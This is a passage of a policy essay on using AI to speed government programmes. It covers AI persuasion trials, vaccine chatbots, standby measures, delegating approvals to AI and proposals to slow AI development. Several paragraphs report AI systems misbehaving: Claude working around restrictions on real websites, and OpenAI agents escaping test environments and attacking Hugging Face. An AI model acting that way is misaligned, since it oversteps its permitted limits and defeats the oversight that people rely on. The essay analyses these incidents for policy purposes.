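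AI can also change opinions on ordinary political questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. Talking to a debater moved people's views on British policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and talking to AI moved them by nearly 5 points more. After the debaters had extra coaching, the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, and its advantage disappeared.

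When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for a decision people make once, such as getting a vaccine that is available the same afternoon. A reform that needs public support for ten years would require repeated conversations, which people may not agree to have.

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI talked to British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, but the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came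 mainly from people who already had. Signing a petition is easy, and the researchers were paying people to take part. They say others should test whether the results hold for harder decisions such as vaccination.

Trials of vaccine chatbots suggest that whether AI can increase public cooperation depends on what is stopping people. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were not, or might not have been, vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. Parents became more willing to have their child vaccinated after either three minutes with a chatbot or three minutes of reading official health information. After 45 days, only the official information still had an effect on willingness. Neither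 led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated.

In a Chinese trial, a chatbot did change parents' behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents in 90 school classes the chatbot for two weeks and compared them with parents in 90 other classes. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had received the vaccine by the end.

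The chatbot didn't make the Chinese parents noticeably more willing to vaccinate or more confident in the vaccine. About 70% were already willing. It seems to have worked by answering practical questions and prompting parents to act, helped by reminders every four days. Of the parents who had it, 49% consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of the others. But families had to pay $48 to $183 a dose themselves, and the version that most preferred was in short supply, often with a wait of six months or more. A larger supply and a public subsidy could have shortened that wait, but a better chatbot could hardly have done so.

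A trial in Hong Kong had a much larger effect. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports that about 68% of South Asian residents who used a chatbot got a flu vaccine within three months, compared with 2% of those who didn't. The difference is so far from the other trials' results that researchers should repeat the study before a government relies on it.

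### Could persuasion by government destroy trust?

Suppose people consult a government's AI because they believe it is honest, and ministers then tell it to raise support for a new tax. Even if everything it says is true, people who find out will wonder what else it has been steering them towards, and some will stop believing it on other subjects, such as vaccines. The government might gain support for the tax but lose the trust that its later programmes depend on. Shulman's hopes for AI advice are especially vulnerable to this because they depend on the public knowing that the advice is honest.

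The usual reply is that open and accurate argument differs from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can check and reject, and doesn't depend on hiding who is speaking or why. The 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues support this, since the AI could still change minds after announcing its purpose, and it needed facts to do so well. A government that argues openly and accurately also has less to lose from exposure, because it has already disclosed what it is doing.

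But university researchers set up the AI in those experiments. Nobody knows whether such conversations would work as well if the AI spoke for a government, particularly with people who already distrust that government and whose cooperation it may need most. An Australian who had received a false debt notice, for example, would have good reason to be suspicious.

In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could hardly tell when a speaker was making things up. A government therefore can't rely on the public to notice when its AI makes false claims. An independent checker would need access to the AI's instructions and a sample of its conversations.

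Ministers might also be tempted to go beyond facts when they want people to act. In the second petition experiment, giving people information about the issue raised signatures by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight approaches. An AI free to combine all of them, including appeals to emotion and later regret, raised signatures by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act is open and honest, and it raised signatures by 21.2 points. A health service whose AI answers questions truthfully and then offers to book the appointment might get most of the benefit without using methods it would be embarrassed to make public.

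## Choosing what to do about the delay that remains

A programme may still take too long after AI has shortened every step it can. If so, a government can start before the advice arrives, let AI make decisions that would otherwise wait for people, or slow the change that makes the programme necessary.

Suppose a government will need a plant that makes protective equipment if someone releases an engineered virus. Building the plant takes 36 months today. Advanced AI will cut this to 18 months, but the government will get the advice to build only 12 months before it needs the plant, so the plant will open six months late.

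### Starting before the advice arrives

A measure's lead time is how far in advance work on it has to start. A government should consider starting now if the lead time is longer than the time it expects to have between getting the advice and needing the measure. Here the lead time is 18 months and the government would have only 12, so waiting for the advice would make the measure six months late, even though the advice is correct and AI has doubled the speed of construction.

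Suppose there is a 20% chance of an outbreak, and each month without the plant during an outbreak would cost $10 billion. The expected loss from opening six months late is 6 × $10 billion × 0.2, or $12 billion. If $3 billion of early work would remove the delay, the expected benefit is four times the cost. But there is an 80% chance that no outbreak will happen, and the minister who spent the money will then have to justify an unused plant.

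The government must start work a year before the advice arrives, which is two years before the need arises. The whole job would take 36 months at today's pace. AI doubles the speed of building, so crews can do 24 months' worth in the 12 months after the advice. They have to do the other 12 months' worth beforehand, without the AI.

The government can limit the risk by spending in stages. Suppose spending $300 million on the site, the permits and a grid connection would remove four of the six months of delay and save an expected $8 billion. Removing the last two months would cost another $2.7 billion and save an expected $4 billion. If new intelligence then cuts the chance of an outbreak to 10%, the first stage is still worth far more than it cost, but the second would save only $2 billion, less than its cost, and the government should drop it.

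The main objection to early work is that it may fit the wrong problem or that AI may overtake it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that later AI can far outdo early efforts, as with the search for new drugs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the equipment would protect people against the virus that appears, and a 50% chance that AI will build so fast that the plant would have been ready in time without the early work. The expected benefit of the early work then falls from $12 billion to $3 billion, which equals its cost.

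Early work can also bias later decisions. An agency with a half-built plant has contractors, staff and a local member of parliament who want it finished, so it may resist advice to build something else. This is a reason to start with steps that are useful for several kinds of plant, such as getting a site approved and connected to the grid, and to leave detailed design until later.

### Measures to keep on standby

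Some measures suit a government that knows it will probably have to act fast but doesn't know exactly what it will have to do.

| Measure | Work done in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law with a trigger | Legislators agree on powers and money that become available when a measurable condition is met | The condition may turn out to measure the wrong thing |
| Standing contract | A supplier agrees on prices and terms before anyone places an order | The government may have to pay for goods it no longer wants |
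| Spare factory capacity | A manufacturer keeps equipment ready | Staff lose skills they don't use |
| Trained reserve staff | People learn the job and agree to be called up | They may be busy elsewhere in the same emergency |
| Approved AI tools | Officials test the tools, buy them and learn to use them | Models become outdated within months |

American unemployment insurance law has a trigger that requires a state to pay extra weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the previous two years. Nobody has to pass a new law in the middle of a recession. But after the 2008 crash, unemployment stayed high for so long that the comparison years were bad too, and the extra benefits would have stopped in states that still needed them. In December 2010 Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. A trigger for AI would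 be harder to write, because legislators would have to specify in advance what counts as a dangerous capability, and a developer could try to stay just below the threshold.

In 2007 Britain signed standing contracts with two manufacturers that let it order a pandemic vaccine as soon as one existed. It used them in the 2009 flu pandemic. The pandemic turned out to be mild, and one of the contracts had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate its way out of buying doses it didn't need. The contracts were probably still worth the expense because they gave Britain early access to the vaccine.

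Work on AI tools should start early, and not only because agencies are slow to adopt AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests collecting good data on a problem and writing well-defined questions, so that AI can help as soon as it is capable enough. Getting this help even a few months sooner could be enormously valuable when progress is very fast. Officials may also distrust or dislike correct advice, and trust takes time to build. Since any particular model will soon be out of date, an agency would do better to approve a set of tests and allow any later model that passes them.

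Some rules are worth working on early because there may be no later chance to influence them. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. A mistake in a new one could last as long, so negotiators who expect much better advice within a few years could include a date on which the agreement lapses unless its members renew it.

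### A vaccine factory on standby

The United States has tried keeping factories ready for a pandemic. In 2012 its health department chose three partners to maintain plants that could switch to emergency production. The goal was to make 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of an outbreak. One partner, Emergent BioSolutions, received about $163 million towards a plant in Baltimore.

When COVID-19 arrived, the government reserved Emergent's capacity with a $628 million order, and both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used the Baltimore plant to make their vaccines. The planners had been preparing for flu, but they had been right to keep the plant flexible enough to make other vaccines. But in June 2020 a manufacturing expert from Operation Warp Speed warned that Emergent didn't have enough trained staff and would need close monitoring.

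In early 2021 workers contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April and resumed only in the summer. The government ended its contract with the company that November. Congressional investigators reported in May 2022 that poor quality control had wasted nearly 400 million doses, although regulators released many others.

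The building and the contract were ready in time, which must have saved months of construction and negotiation, but the plant lacked practice at making vaccines on that scale. A factory that makes an ordinary vaccine every day and switches over in an emergency would probably have done better. However, the switch would interrupt the supply of the ordinary vaccine, and the government might have to pay for that as well.

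Standby measures also need money in years when they aren't used. The US national stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic. Congress and successive administrations never fully replaced them, and hospitals ran short in 2020. A planner should therefore ask who will pay to maintain a standby measure after the people who set it up have left office.

### Letting AI give approvals

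The government could also make up the six months by shortening the approvals. Suppose seven of the plant's 18 months are spent waiting for officials, and six of those seven are for checks against written standards, such as fire safety and air quality. If AI could make these checks and grant the permits within days, the plant would open almost on time with no early work.

| Decision | What AI could do | Time saved | Check that disappears |
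|---|---|---|---|
| Whether plans meet a published standard | Approve them, with a right of appeal to a person | Weeks or months in a queue | An official who might notice something odd that the standard doesn't cover |
| Whether a law's trigger has been met | Check the data and release the money | Days or weeks | A finance official's chance to question the data |
| Which security measures a simple website needs | Choose and test them | Months of signatures | Managers who can be blamed if it goes wrong |
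| Which town gets the plant | Choose a site without a hearing | Months of hearings and votes | Residents' chance to object to someone they can vote out |

In the first three rows, AI would mostly perform a task, checking whether a case meets a standard set by somebody with authority. In the last row, AI would hold authority, because its decision would settle a conflict between people's interests and bind the losers. German law draws a similar line. Since 2017, it has let agencies fully automate a decision only where legislation permits this and the official would have had no discretion.

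The line is easy to draw for a single fire door, but many small decisions can add up to a policy. An AI that decides which of 100,000 claims look suspicious enough to delay has a lot of power over the people who made them, even if each decision follows a rule. Australia's social security law already treated a computer's decision as the decision of a senior official, but this did not protect the victims of Robodebt.

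Removing people can also remove chances to catch a mistake. Suppose 12 officials check the plant's plans one after another, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. The flaw gets past all 12 only 1.4% of the time. If AI replaces eight of the officials, it has to catch 94% of such flaws by itself to keep the plant equally safe. Running the same AI eight times would add little, because it would probably miss the same flaw each time. Advanced AI may well be that accurate, and the calculation overstates how many flaws the officials would catch, since people who sign last often assume that the earlier signatories looked carefully. But somebody should measure the AI's accuracy before the officials move to other work.

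A government could keep some of the protection by letting AI's approvals take effect unless an official objects within two days. For eight approvals in sequence, this adds 16 days, which is still far less than six months. It works only if the official has time to read them. Someone who receives 500 approvals a day will object to almost none, and the public will wrongly believe that a person is really checking them.

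Decisions that officials can reverse are the safest to delegate to AI. If AI wrongly approves the ventilation system in an equipment plant, the owner can replace it, but nobody can take back a virus's genetic sequence after AI wrongly approves its release.

### Governments that have given AI a formal role

Albania has nominally gone furthest in handing government decisions to AI. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. Rama said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step.

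Diella's legal position was much weaker than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and making it work, so a person still held the office's authority. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of tenders. The allegations concerned people, not the software, but they point to a weakness in the plan, which is that the people who write the software's instructions and choose its data can still be bribed.

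The United Arab Emirates gave AI a more modest role. In June 2025 its government announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. An adviser without a vote can help ministers prepare decisions faster while they remain answerable for the results. It saves much less time if the delay comes from disagreement among ministers.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

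In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority AI should ever have. On 18 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *New York Times* that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He added that it could happen accidentally as well as deliberately.

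A week later Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

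Amodei's distinction is sound, and his example also shows how much a task can include. A self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions every minute, but its passenger chooses the destination and a legislature sets the speed limit. The Decoder reported that OpenAI similarly described "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people. That still leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable in pursuing those goals.

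The case for delegating decisions to AI is strongest when people are too slow to be useful. If an AI-run cyberattack can spread through a power company's network in ten minutes, a defence that needs an official's signature will come too late. AI could also treat similar cases more consistently than many tired officials would, and it could record its reasons for each decision. If people die because of a delay, requiring a human signature adds to the deaths, so it isn't obvious that an accountable official who takes six months is better than an unaccountable system that takes a day.

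The case against delegation is that people need someone to blame, question and remove. Voters can't dismiss an AI, a court can't punish it, and the minister who relied on it can say that the system decided. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a slower danger, that people might hand over one function after another to AI systems that do the work better, with good reasons each time, and end up with little influence. An official who hasn't judged an application for ten years may no longer be able to tell when AI judges one badly.

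There is also evidence that current systems don't always respect limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An AI that grants permits would constantly meet obstacles, such as a missing document or a database it isn't allowed to open, and its employer would need it to stop and ask.

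A fully aligned AI would stop, but officials would have to decide whether to trust it before anyone could be certain it was aligned. They would also need a new law to give it powers that existing law reserves for people. If that law takes 18 months to pass, it will come too late for a plant the country needs in 12 months.

### Slowing the change

More time can improve decisions as well as allow more buildings to be finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that the group would probably have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide.

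The two writers suggest postponing particular problems until people can use superintelligence to solve them, though they don't conclude that fast progress is bad overall. For example, countries could agree for now not to send probes that could settle other solar systems, leaving time to work out who should own what. Postponing works when only a few parties could cause the problem and all of them can be persuaded to wait. It wouldn't help with an engineered virus, because the people most likely to release one wouldn't agree to wait.

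Other proposals would slow AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. But today's models show how alignment can go wrong, and he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

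OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similarly written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

On 30 November 2026 both companies published plans. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first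 limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would wait longer for its benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

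Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. More than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it had already stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, when an agent escaped from a test environment.

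Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. The example of the plant shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose companies normally take four months to get from one model to the next, all progress stops during the wait, and the danger from the virus depends entirely on how capable AI is.

| Wait after each new model | Plant needed after | Plant ready after 18 months |
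|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months late |
| 14 days | 13.4 months | 4.6 months late |
| 60 days | 18 months | On time |
| 90 days | 21 months | 3 months early |

These are the most favourable figures, because in practice researchers would keep working with older models while they waited. The table also assumes the rule is already in force. If Congress takes six months to pass a 60-day wait, half of the 12 months will go by at full speed, the need will arrive after 15 months, and the plant will be three months late. Even a 90-day wait would have to begin within four months for the plant to be ready on time.

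A limit based on perplexity has a different weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his 4 December reply to OpenAI on behalf of Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies at the limit could therefore keep making their models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning.

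Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how large this gap might be. Models with the same perplexity still became more capable, about half as fast as the best downloadable models did. If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be worth having, but companies would probably find more ways around a cap once their profits depended on it.

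The companies' critics object to who is making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, and the company promised to revise it after some safety campaigners said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If people who all want more safety can't agree on a bill, opponents of any slowdown will find it easier to delay one.

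### Plan A

The most detailed plan for slowing AI is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In this plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, set out four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for 80,000 Hours. Governments should prevent an intelligence explosion, make companies publish their AI research, and let other companies and countries catch up. They should also keep the arrangement reversible by agreeing to destroy data centres built after the deal if it collapses. Otherwise a new race would start with far more computing power than the old one and go even faster.

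Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the others. The group estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centres, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

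But inspectors can only report a violation, and somebody still has to act on the report. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change. The countries would also have to trust the equipment, the inspectors and each other's declarations. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he envisions to that of American and Soviet officials in the Second World War, who were in constant contact despite their deep distrust of each other. But the two countries had a common enemy, and their alliance broke down soon after its defeat.

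The extra decade would give governments more time to act, but they would also have much more to do each year. Plan A allows the economy to double every year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. At that rate, the economy would grow to 16 times its original size during a four-year government programme. Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than these numbers suggest, because people would still think at their usual speed, but he still expects the period to be bewildering.

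Slowing AI can also delay the help a government is counting on. If the AI that cuts construction from 36 months to 18 arrives three years later, plants will keep taking 36 months to build for another three years. Plan A avoids part of this problem by letting AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and pausing there. Amodei's objection about medical benefits still applies to the plan, since some patients would die waiting for treatments that superintelligence might have found.

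Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The plan may also start too late. In the scenario, Congress passes only minor reforms before AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner then negotiates with China. The winner would take office in January 2029, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He told Lawfare in August that he considers 2030 rather late for superintelligence, and that he may regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, partly because this would make an agreement with China more likely.

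Checking compliance with an AI agreement also takes time to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would require designing and installing special hardware. If that takes three years and a president wants to sign an agreement in early 2029, engineers would have needed to start in early 2026. The sooner they start now, the shorter the period in which each country would have to take the other's word.
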